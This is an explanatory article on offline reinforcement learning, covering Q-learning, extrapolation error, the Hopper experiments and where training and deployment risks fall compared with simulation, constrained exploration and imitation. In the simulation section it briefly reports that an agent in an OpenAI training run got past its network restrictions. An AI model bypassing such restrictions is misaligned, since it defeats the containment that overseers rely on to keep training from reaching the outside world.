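# Offline reinforcement learning: learning policies from fixed logged data, and how safe they are to deploy

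## What is offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of earlier decisions to train a computer program to make sequences of decisions, without letting the program act while it trains. The record might hold the treatment histories of a hospital's patients, or every movement that a robot arm has made under its old controller. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error: the program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again, often many thousands of times. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reasons for avoiding trial and error, which is expensive in robotics and education, and dangerous in driving and medicine. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, and clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained one, so past records may be the only way to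 apply reinforcement learning in medicine.

Wrong guesses made while training on old medical records cannot injure the patients they describe, because those patients' treatment has already ended. But the resulting policy may treat new patients badly, or treat them well on average while seriously harming a few. Harmless training, good average performance and safety therefore each need separate evidence.

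### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the world is in some state s, and the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number that measures how good that step was. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's condition this morning, the action a dose, and the reward one point for each day the patient improves. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Such a system is called a Markov decision process, and its independence from earlier states and actions is called the Markov property.

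A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, in symbols π(a | s). Following a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, a chain of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, in which a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

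With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over chance, both in the policy's choices and in the world's responses. This goal is the same online and offline. J(π) always refers to what happens when the policy actually runs, and an offline learner never gets to see that.

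The designer chooses the reward, and can do so after the data is collected. *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) logs only states, actions and next states, so the designer can add costs later and change them without collecting new data. But a harm the designer forgets to include has no effect on the return. Discounting also creates a bias towards the short term, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) notes. At γ = 0.9, a disaster fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of what it would count for today.

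The Markov property is also an idealisation. A hospital record, for example, holds blood tests and pulse readings, which give only partial information about the patient's state. A more general formalism covers this case, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) reports that most work in the field ignores it and treats the observations as if they were complete.

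### The Q-function and one step of Q-learning

Many algorithms look for a good policy by way of a Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting with s and a, then following π.

The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, breaks this long sum into two parts. The value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

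Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ],

with the next state s′ coming from the world and the next action a′ from the policy. The best possible policy has a Q-function too, Q⋆, and it satisfies a similar equation in which the next action is simply the best one available:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ].

Anyone who knew Q⋆ could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, with no need to plan ahead.

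Q-learning turns the second equation into a procedure. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them one transition at a time. After a transition from s to s′ by action a with reward r, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Say the current estimate for an action is 2, the transition brought a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.17.

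The target contains another estimate, the 3, which may also be wrong. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Shao cites the classic proof that, in a finite problem, Q-learning still converges to Q⋆ if every combination of state and action keeps coming up. A fixed log that lacks some combinations can't meet this condition, however many times its entries are reused.

### Who collects the data, and when

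Nothing in the update requires that the transition came from the learner's own current policy. That makes three arrangements possible.

| Setting | Who collects the data | When | What happens to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The current policy | Afresh after every update | The learner discards it |
| Off-policy, as usually practised | The current policy and its predecessors | Throughout training | The learner stores and reuses it |
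| Offline | The behaviour policy, which is often unknown | Once, before training begins | There is no other data |

The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever made the logged decisions. Researchers write it as π_β and the dataset as a set of transitions, D = {(s, a, s′, r)}. On-policy and off-policy learning are both usually online, meaning that the learner keeps acting and observing the results as its policy changes. "Off-policy" can also mean any learning from another policy's data, so some older papers call the offline case "fully off-policy".

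In principle, any off-policy algorithm can run offline. Levine and colleagues describe how to convert Q-learning by filling its store of past experience with the log beforehand and setting the number of new samples per round to zero. The program still runs, but it usually learns a poor policy because it was designed to correct its errors with new experience.

### Copying the log and improving on it

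Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use a log of decisions, which is to imitate them. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the logged actions from the logged states, typically by picking the policy that gives those actions the highest probability. It needs no rewards, and Shao describes the usual cloning dataset as state-action pairs alone. Cloning can do well if most of the log comes from experts, and researchers routinely use it as a baseline for offline methods.

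Small copying errors can accumulate, however. A clone that makes a mistake may end up in a situation its teacher never faced, where it has no example to follow and makes another. Levine and colleagues cite a theorem on how fast these mistakes can add up. If a clone trained on correct actions errs at a rate ε on the states in its data, the best general bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner could visit the states its own policy leads to and be given the correct actions there, the bound would grow only with Hε. For 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1. A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 decisions guarantees nothing, although many clones will do much better than the worst case.

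Cloning is also limited by its aim, which is only to match the behaviour policy. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards as well, to search for a policy that performs better than anyone in the log did.

Suppose a log holds two trajectories. One starts at A, passes through a junction M and ends in a dead end, with reward 0. The other starts at B, also passes through M and reaches a goal, with reward 1 on the final step. No logged trajectory runs from A to the goal. Let the discount factor be γ = 0.9.

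In the data, one traveller left M for the dead end and one for the goal, so a clone takes each exit half the time. Starting from A, it has a 50% chance of a reward of 1 on its second step, so its expected return is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Q-learning learns from single transitions, regardless of which trajectory they came from. Over repeated passes through the log, the value of moving from M to the goal rises to 1, while the value of moving from M to the dead end stays at 0. The move from A to M earns no immediate reward, but its value becomes 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9. The resulting policy goes from A to M and then always to the goal, earning 0.9, twice as much as the clone.

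This is called stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different trajectories into trajectories that are not in the dataset, and notes that earlier offline algorithms did this implicitly through the Bellman equation. Under that equation, a good outcome after M raises the value of M, and so the value of every move that leads there. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) treats stitching as characteristic of temporal-difference methods, the bootstrapping family that includes Q-learning, and uses its own example to argue that plain supervised learning lacks this ability.

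This example is easy for Q-learning for two reasons. First, M is the same state in both trajectories. If the traveller from A had arrived with an empty tank and the log omitted the fuel gauge, the value of 0.9 would be wrong. Second, both exits from M appear in the log, so the maximum in the update never includes an untried action. Real datasets seldom cover every action in this way.

In the example, cloning only the trajectories with high returns would discard the only record of what to do at A. It is also hard to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour, as Prudencio and colleagues point out. If an exit gives a reward of 1 in one of ten attempts and 0 in the rest, filtering by return keeps only the success for the policy to copy, whereas a Q-function fitted to all ten attempts estimates the exit's value at about 0.1.

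The size of this advantage depends on the problem. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, using theory and experiments on robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games. They found that offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. With sufficiently noisy, mediocre data, it can even beat cloning on expert data, especially in tasks with many steps. These results hold only under certain conditions, and copying a competent expert is still the sensible choice in many cases.

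### From "batch" to "offline"

Researchers studied the problem for years as batch reinforcement learning. The best-known early algorithm is fitted Q-iteration. Ernst and colleagues first described it in 2003, and Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named it and tested it on a range of control problems in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has to produce a policy from a set of four-tuples (state, action, reward, next state). They made no particular assumption about how the set was gathered.

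Fitted Q-iteration turns the task into a series of ordinary regression problems:

1. Start with a Q-function that is zero everywhere.
2. For every four-tuple in the log, compute the target r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), using the current Q-function.
3. Fit a new Q-function that predicts these targets from the states and actions, with any regression method.
4. Return to step 2, and after enough rounds take the action with the highest value in each state.

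Each round extends the value estimates one step further ahead. On the log with the junction, the estimates after the first round include only the immediate rewards, so moving from M to the goal is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0. The second round raises the values of the moves from A and B to 0.9, and later rounds change nothing.

Larger problems take more rounds, and Ernst and colleagues give a bound for deciding how many. If no reward exceeds B in size, the policy after N rounds falls short of the optimum by at most 2γᴺB / (1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and B = 1, it takes 94 rounds to bring this below 0.01. But the bound holds only if each round computes its Q-function exactly. Regression on a finite log gives only an approximation, and with some regression methods the sequence of Q-functions may never converge.

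Riedmiller replaced the regression trees of Ernst and colleagues with a small neural network and tested it on a simulated pole that tips over unless a controller pushes it back. He logged episodes in which the pole started upright and was pushed at random until it fell, which took about six control cycles of a tenth of a second each. He then trained the network on these records alone. With 50 episodes, 23 of 50 training runs produced a controller that kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 200 episodes, about two minutes of experience, all 50 runs did. Every logged episode ended in a fall, and a policy trained to imitate the log would also have pushed at random. However, conditions were favourable because the state had only two dimensions and random pushing tried all three possible actions.

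For another task in the same paper, driving an underpowered car up a hill, Riedmiller let the learner gather more episodes with its latest Q-function and add them to the log. Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller (2012), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning*, called learning from a fixed log "pure" batch learning and learning from a log that is added to "growing" batch learning. Growing batch learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, as Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) describe it in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, a fixed policy collects a batch and may then be updated for the next round. Researchers now define offline reinforcement learning as only the pure kind.

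Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" had come to mean either a fixed dataset or any program that consumes data in chunks and then fetches more. Riedmiller had already written of "batch or off-line" learning in 2005, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes used "offline setting" a year before Levine and colleagues' tutorial. Prudencio and colleagues date the start of the field's rapid growth to late 2018, when the first of a new generation of algorithms built for fixed data appeared.

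### Where the logs come from

Many of the most valuable logs record human decisions, such as doctors' choices of treatment or sales staff's conversations with customers. People often act on information that the logs leave out, which can mislead a learner. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A program given the prices and sales but not the dates may learn that higher prices increase sales.

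Other logs come from machines already in service, run by controllers that engineers designed by hand. These logs are often plentiful and consistent. Consistency is a drawback here because a controller that always responds to a situation in the same way produces no data on the alternatives. Demonstrations, in which an expert performs a task to teach it, are similarly narrow but at least show the task done well. Random exploration, as in Riedmiller's pole experiment, produces highly varied data but very poor performance. It is suitable for a simulator or a cheap robot, but hospitals would not permit it.

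Large datasets often combine data from several policies. Levine and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that keeps everything it has recorded while learning earlier dishes. It might learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from its records of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. The behaviour policy for such a log is a blend of the policies that produced it, and learning methods that require the behaviour policy have to estimate it from the data. Prudencio and colleagues warn that these methods can fail badly if the estimate is crude, for example if it assumes a single typical action where the log contains several.

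## Which dangers of training does it remove, and which does it leave?

The safety argument for training offline has four steps:

1. A program that learns by trial and error starts out incompetent.
2. To improve, it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know.
3. Some of those actions turn out to be harmful.
4. A program that does not act while it trains cannot cause harm in this way.

The last step is true almost by definition. The argument's value depends on how much harm online learners actually cause, and on whether offline training prevents that harm or only moves it to another time or person.

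### Counting the harm in online training

In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a real legged robot learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. At first it shuffled slowly backwards. After five minutes it could inch unsteadily forward, but it took fifteen to adopt a more conservative gait that kept it balanced. People had to lift it and turn it round during training. *Grow Your Limits* (2023), another study of robots that learn on real ground, notes that falls damage the robot and prolong training.

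Researchers can count falls over much longer runs in simulation. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm, and averaged the results over ten runs. Ant, a four-legged robot, fell 37,600 times in 8 million steps, about once every 213 steps. A model of Unitree's four-legged Go1 fell 17,458 times in 16 million steps, about once every 916 steps. An episode without a fall lasts 1,000 steps.

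These totals overstate what a real robot would go through, since the robot in *A Walk in the Park* needed fewer than 20,000 steps of practice. But they also show that an agent may remain incompetent well beyond the start of training. PPO ended with an average reward of 259 on Ant, where the researchers had set the success threshold at 2,250.

Other harms consist of breaking a rule. Researchers track them with a constraint cost, a signal separate from the reward that must stay below a limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tests, to measure how far four algorithms designed to respect such a limit exceeded it during training. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to move forward without going faster than 1.41 metres per second, and a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25. After 500 million steps, all four algorithms had produced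 safe policies. But three had exceeded the limit during training, the worst by an average of more than 25 over the whole run. The fourth never exceeded it but barely learned to move.

The size of the problem varies a good deal between tasks. On two other tasks in the same set, no algorithm ever exceeded the limit, which was so loose that even plain PPO finished within it. On two navigation tasks, all four algorithms exceeded the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the learner must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them, which is also the second step of the argument.

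An offline learner would have added nothing to any of these counts.

### What offline training leaves in place

Daneshmand and colleagues grant that offline learning causes no additional falls, but point out that it presupposes a dataset whose collection "incurred its own failures". How much this matters depends on why the data were collected. Old hospital records add no risk, because the patients would have received treatment anyway. If engineers collect data specifically for training, by letting a machine act at random or by saving the experience of an earlier online learner, any harm happens earlier, during collection. Riedmiller's logged falls did no harm only because his pole was simulated.

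Offline training also removes an online learner's way of finding its mistakes. Suppose a program has to choose between two treatments, and each case ends after one choice. One treatment is worth 3, and the program estimates its value correctly. The other is worth 0, but the program estimates its value at 5. An online learner with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the worthless treatment, gets a reward of 0, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way to 0. The estimate falls from 5 to 4.5, then 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and 2.95. After five bad results, the program switches to the better treatment.

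If the log contains no case of the worthless treatment, an offline learner keeps its estimate of 5 and, once deployed, will choose that treatment for every patient until somebody intervenes. It harms nobody during training, but after deployment it may harm many more than the five patients the online learner harmed while correcting its error. This is an example of extrapolation error, which is error in the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover. It is the main reason ordinary algorithms fail on fixed datasets.

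An offline policy's first deployment is unusually important because it is the policy's first real test. An online learner's final policy, by contrast, usually differs only a little from versions that have just been running in the same environment. Because the four humanoid policies were already running, Tomilin and colleagues could observe that all of them ended up within the speed limit. The developer of an offline policy can estimate its performance from the log beforehand, but the gaps in the data that affect the policy also affect the estimate.

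Some deployment risk would remain even after perfect training. *SafeFall* (2025) treats falls by humanoid robots as inevitable and tries to reduce the damage they cause. A monitor runs alongside the normal controller without interfering, and when it detects a state from which the robot can no longer recover, a protective response takes over. The system was tested on a full-scale Unitree G1 robot. Offline training can't replace this kind of protection, because the falls happen after training.

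A log can easily miss rare disasters. If a disaster strikes in one episode out of 10,000, a log of 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. A policy with the same disaster rate would average 100 disasters over a million episodes. Observing 10,000 episodes without a disaster shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Even that bound applies only to the people or controllers who produced the log. The new policy will act differently, and its rate could be much higher.

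An online learner that trained for 10,000 episodes at the same rate would have the same blind spot. Logs from careful operators have another, because disasters are rare in them partly as a result of the operators avoiding whatever leads to disasters. If no nurse has ever given ten times the normal dose, the records contain nothing about its effects. PPO's 37,600 falls on Ant provided many examples of falling, while a log from a competent walking controller might contain hardly any.

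A badly chosen reward causes harm whether a policy learns from logged data or new data. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for research on safe reinforcement learning, includes results for four algorithms that maximise reward and ignore cost. On simulated running tasks with a target cost of 25, they finished with costs between about 450 and 960. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot that learned to put down a plate did so safely in over 80% of attempts when its reward penalised damage, and in almost none when it did not.

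Adding a reward term for safety can itself produce unsafe behavior. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a first attempt that rewarded a falling robot for bracing itself with its arms. The simulated robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break the joints of a real one.

These learners all trained online in simulation, but the problem was the reward, and an offline learner with the same reward would pursue the same goal. It might miss a particular loophole if the log contained no behaviour close to it, though designers shouldn't count on that. The humanoid's developers could also watch what the robot did and change the reward in response. Someone who trains only on a log sees a curve of estimated values, but no behaviour until the policy is run.

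### Where the alternatives put the risk

Offline learning is one of several ways to avoid unrestricted trial and error in the real world, and the risk arises in a different place with each.

| Approach | Who or what bears the risk during training | Main uncertainty at first deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then transfer | Nothing real, if the simulator is sealed off | Whether the world behaves like the simulator |
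| Constrained online exploration | The real system, within limits | Whether conditions stay as they were in training |
| Imitation | The demonstrator | What the copy does in situations the demonstrator never met |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Whoever made the logged decisions | Choices that nobody in the log made |

None of these methods is safe by construction. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by the guarantees they offer. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning and works without a model of the system's dynamics. That entry covers learning from a simulator, the real system or a fixed dataset. In every case, formal safety guarantees require additional mechanisms.

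A fall in a simulator does no damage, so the learner can fall tens of thousands of times. In 2020, Levine and colleagues called training in simulation pragmatic and often effective. But they saw its popularity in robotics and driving as a sign that offline methods were not good enough, since many engineers would not need to build detailed simulators by hand if they could train on existing data. In 2026, Daneshmand and colleagues still describe massively parallel simulation as the way recent methods train capable walking controllers.

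The risk returns when the policy moves to the real machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a policy trained in simulation to balance a real four-legged robot on two legs managed two jumps before losing its balance, and up to four after further training on the robot itself. This gap is harmless, but a similar one in a policy that doses patients could cause harm. Simulated training also protects the outside world only if the learner cannot reach it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in one of its training runs had got past its network restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

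**Constrained exploration.** The learner practises on the real system, with limits on what it can do. The two-legged balancing robot had a second policy, trained for safety, that could take over. With this help, the robot learned a more efficient gait from 45 minutes of real-world data and a narrow "catwalk" gait from 29 minutes without falling once. Learning to balance on two legs took 28 minutes, with fewer than five falls. An earlier system, in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), combined a safety constraint with a schedule of walking directions that kept the robot inside its training area. It needed less than a tenth as many manual resets as the best previous system. *Grow Your Limits* discourages actions whose results the learner predicts badly. It reports fewer falls but claims no formal guarantee.

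These are good results, and for small robots they weaken the claim that online learning is too dangerous, but they depend heavily on the safeguard. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a method in which a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the simulated robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe. Falls dropped from 37,600 to 866 on Ant and from 17,458 to 830 on the Go1 model. But the recovery controller also has to be trained, and when the researchers counted all the falls from that training against a single run, the reductions shrank to factors of 2.0 and 2.8. On Ant this implies roughly 18,000 falls while training the recovery controller. Those falls can be spread over several later runs that use the same controller, and they matter little if it learns in a simulator before it protects a real robot. On another simulated body, poor recovery controllers led to about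 three times as many falls as PPO without a safeguard.

Constraints written into the learning algorithm are easier to add but less dependable. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which maximises reward subject to a limit on a measure of harm, such as falls, worked well in the same study on the easiest body, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, with 17 falls against PPO's 3,899. On the Go1 model, the researchers set a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but CPO settled at 0.96. It fell 37,364 times in total, more than twice as often as PPO. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that a stricter safety budget early in training reduces the first burst of violations but doesn't eliminate it. Some violations remain because the learner can't reliably avoid danger before it has learned what is dangerous.

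A policy that imitates a competent expert shares many of the safety properties of one trained by offline reinforcement learning. It does no harm during training, its errors go uncorrected, and it is first tested when it is deployed. But a wrong reward cannot affect it, and it has no value estimates that could lead it to choose an untried action. Its copying errors can still add up, though according to Schoellig and colleagues engineers can allow for them by building in safety margins or by correcting any action that would break a constraint. Imitation therefore looks like the more cautious choice when matching a good expert is enough, because the extra risk of offline reinforcement learning comes from trying to improve on the logged behaviour.

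Daneshmand and colleagues suggest using constrained exploration (online training with a recovery controller) when no adequate dataset exists, or when building the controller costs less than collecting a dataset. Otherwise, they prefer offline learning. They also describe offline learning as the competing approach when even one fall during training is unacceptable. A hospital has no controller that can return a patient to an earlier state, but it may have years of records.

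## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning fail on a fixed dataset?

Q-learning found the best route through the junction M because both exits from M were in the log. When a log leaves out some of the available actions, the same update can produce a policy much worse than the one that collected the data. The trouble starts with the maximum in the target:

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but the action a′ does not. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. Training then goes wrong in five steps:

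1. To update the value of a logged action, the algorithm needs the value of the best action in the next state.
2. Some of the candidate actions never occur in the log in that state, or in any similar state.
3. A neural network outputs a value for them anyway. This value is an extrapolation from other entries, and no logged outcome corrects it.
4. Some of these values are too high and others too low. The maximum picks the highest, which is likely to be one of those that are too high.
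5. The inflated value enters the target for the logged action and raises its value too. Later rounds pass the error further back, to the actions that lead to that state.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the error in the third step "extrapolation error". They note that it can make estimates too high or too low, and that maximisation turns it into a persistent overestimate. Suppose every action in some state is worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With one action, the estimate is right on average. With two, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher of the two averages 0.5. With ten, the highest estimate averages 0.998, and a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many actions to choose from.

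Online learners overestimate for the same reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the offline problem as this bias with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the dataset. Online, trial and error corrects the overestimate, as in the earlier example of the two treatments. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error may even help online learners, because it leads them to explore unfamiliar actions.

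The overrated actions can be extreme. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that logged actions in several datasets averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size, but the actions with the highest estimated values almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. If stronger actions earned more within the data, a network may continue that trend to actions far stronger than any in the log. A rising trend in the control of a single joint can be enough to cause this. Layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising networks, did not fix the problem.

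### A worked example

A simple example has one state, which repeats forever, and two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of a is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, from taking a forever. The correct value of b is 0.9 × 10 = 9, from taking b once and a from then on. The log contains thousands of entries for a and none for b.

Now suppose that the network always rates b one unit above a, when it should be one unit below. The maximum picks b, and each round of updates sets

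Q(a) ← 1 + 0.9 × (Q(a) + 1) = 1.9 + 0.9 × Q(a).

The estimate for a starts at 0, rises to 1.9, 3.61, 5.15 and so on, and settles at 19, because 1.9 + 0.9 × 19 = 19. The network's estimate for b is 20, so the resulting policy always picks b and earns 0, while the behaviour policy earned 10.

The estimate for a is wrong by 9, even though the log records exactly what a does. More entries for a would not correct the estimate. The training error would not reveal the problem either, because the estimate, 19, equals its target.

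A proportional error can be worse. If the network rates b at 1.2 times a, the update becomes

Q(a) ← 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × Q(a) = 1 + 1.08 × Q(a),

and the estimate never settles. It passes 570 after 50 rounds and 27,000 after 100, in a world where no policy can earn more than 10. With γ = 0.9, this happens whenever the network overrates b by a factor of about 1.11 or more. With γ = 0.99, a factor of just over 1.01 is enough.

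An online learner with a separate estimate for each action would recover by trying b, and its estimate for a would eventually settle at the correct 10.

### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes: absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

Missing data causes the failure in the example above. If the learner stores its values in a table, with one cell for each combination of state and action, the cell for an unlogged combination never changes from its arbitrary starting value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning then finds the optimal values for a different problem, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives that starting value as its reward. With a neural network, updates for other combinations also change the estimates for missing actions. These estimates can be arbitrarily bad unless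 the log contains enough similar cases.

Model bias comes from seeing too few outcomes of an action whose results depend on chance. Suppose a treatment helps one patient in ten, but the log contains a single use of it, which succeeded. The learner will then compute its targets as if success were certain. If outcomes don't depend on chance, one example of each action in each state is enough to learn what it does. Otherwise, the error disappears only with infinite data.

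Training mismatch can occur even when the data are sufficient. Training usually draws entries uniformly from the log, so the network fits common actions most closely. If a log contains 999 uses of one action and one use of another, an error of 10 on the rare action adds about as much to the total squared error as an error of 0.32 on every use of the common one. A new policy that prefers the rare action therefore relies on the network where it fits worst. Giving more weight to entries that the new policy would favour can help, but only if the log contains such entries.

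This problem also affects methods that don't use neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older technique that estimates an action's value by averaging over logged uses of the same action in nearby states. The task has two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking the first action in the first state. The log contains one cycle, with the first action taken in the first state and the second action in the second state. With only one example of each action, the method gives each action the same value in both states. At γ = 0.9, these values are about 5.26 for the first action and 4.74 for the second. The policy therefore always takes the first action, even in the second state, where it earns no reward, so it performs badly even though every logged action was optimal.

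### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. Its controls are continuous, so an algorithm cannot compare all the actions. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method that trains two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output the action with the highest estimate, replacing the maximum in Q-learning.

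In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and a second learned only from the first agent's data.

| Experiment | Data | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first agent experienced in 1 million steps of training, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety | Performed significantly worse than the first agent, with highly unstable value estimates |
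| Concurrent | The first agent's growing record, from which both agents learned at the same time for 1 million steps | Performed far worse than the first agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
| Imitation | 1 million steps from a first agent that had already finished training | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn as its value estimates rapidly diverged |

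The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable. When it overrated an action, it was likely to try that action, and the result went into the shared data. The second agent started with a different policy and overrated different actions, which the first agent had no particular reason to try.

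The imitation experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can fail even when the log contains good behaviour. An expert rarely takes poor actions, so the log contains little data to correct an overestimate of their value. Behavioural cloning did best on this task because it never has to estimate the value of untried actions.

DDPG could learn offline when the logged data covered the task well. It succeeded with just 5,000 steps of random actions on two much smaller problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. These tasks are simple enough for random actions to cover most of the possible situations. On harder tasks, random actions generally reach too few of the relevant states.

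### How the error accumulates

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed how the error grows from round to round. They write ζₖ for the total error after round k, meaning the distance between the current estimate and the optimal value Q⋆. They write δₖ for the Bellman error, which is the distance between the new estimate and the target it should match. The two are related by

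ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ].

Each round can therefore add a new error to the discounted worst error at the next step. If the Bellman error is 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the upper bound on the total error rises from 1 to 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 100. Training directly reduces the Bellman error only for logged actions. In the one-state example, the Bellman error ends at 0 for action a and 2 for action b. The whole error of 9 in the value of a comes from the discounted error at the next step.

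Kumar and colleagues show this spread of errors in a small grid world. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy usually heads for the bottom right and only occasionally tries something else. Ordinary updates carried large errors from rarely visited parts of the grid into parts that the data covered well.

They also trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on expert data from the simulated runner HalfCheetah. The resulting policies had negative returns, although their estimated values were large and positive. Adding more data from the same expert did not fix the problem, presumably because it added little about the actions that the expert avoided. The problem resembles overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample, but more data usually reduces overfitting.

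An ordinary algorithm often gave better results when trained on data from a random policy. Such a policy performs badly, but it chooses every action with equal probability, so no action is out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that untried actions are one of the main sources of error. This explanation also fits DDPG's success on the two small tasks.

Several later methods build on this explanation. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, and BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, limit which actions the update can use, while conservative Q-learning penalises high values for untried actions.

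### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

All of these errors arise during training from a mismatch in actions, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls action distribution shift. The states in the update all come from the log, so only the action can be unfamiliar.

State distribution shift appears when the policy runs. Actions that differ from those in the log lead to different states, and the policy may soon reach situations the log never recorded. This can happen even if training produced no inflated values. Behavioural cloning shows the effect in isolation because it has no Q-function to overestimate.

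*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the H²ε bound on a clone's mistakes that Levine and colleagues cite. Suppose a clone makes H = 100 decisions per run and errs at an average rate of ε = 0.001 on the states its teacher visited. If it always stayed on such states, it would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run. But after one mistake, every later decision may also be wrong.

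The damage depends on when the first mistake happens. In the worst case, all the error is concentrated in the first decision, which goes wrong with probability 0.1 and spoils all 100 decisions when it does. The expected number of mistakes is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals H²ε and is a hundred times the 0.1 we would expect from the measured error rate. If the error is spread evenly over the run, the worst case is still about 5 mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same numbers.

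Their remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), is to let the learner act and have the expert label the states it reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert supply the correct action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

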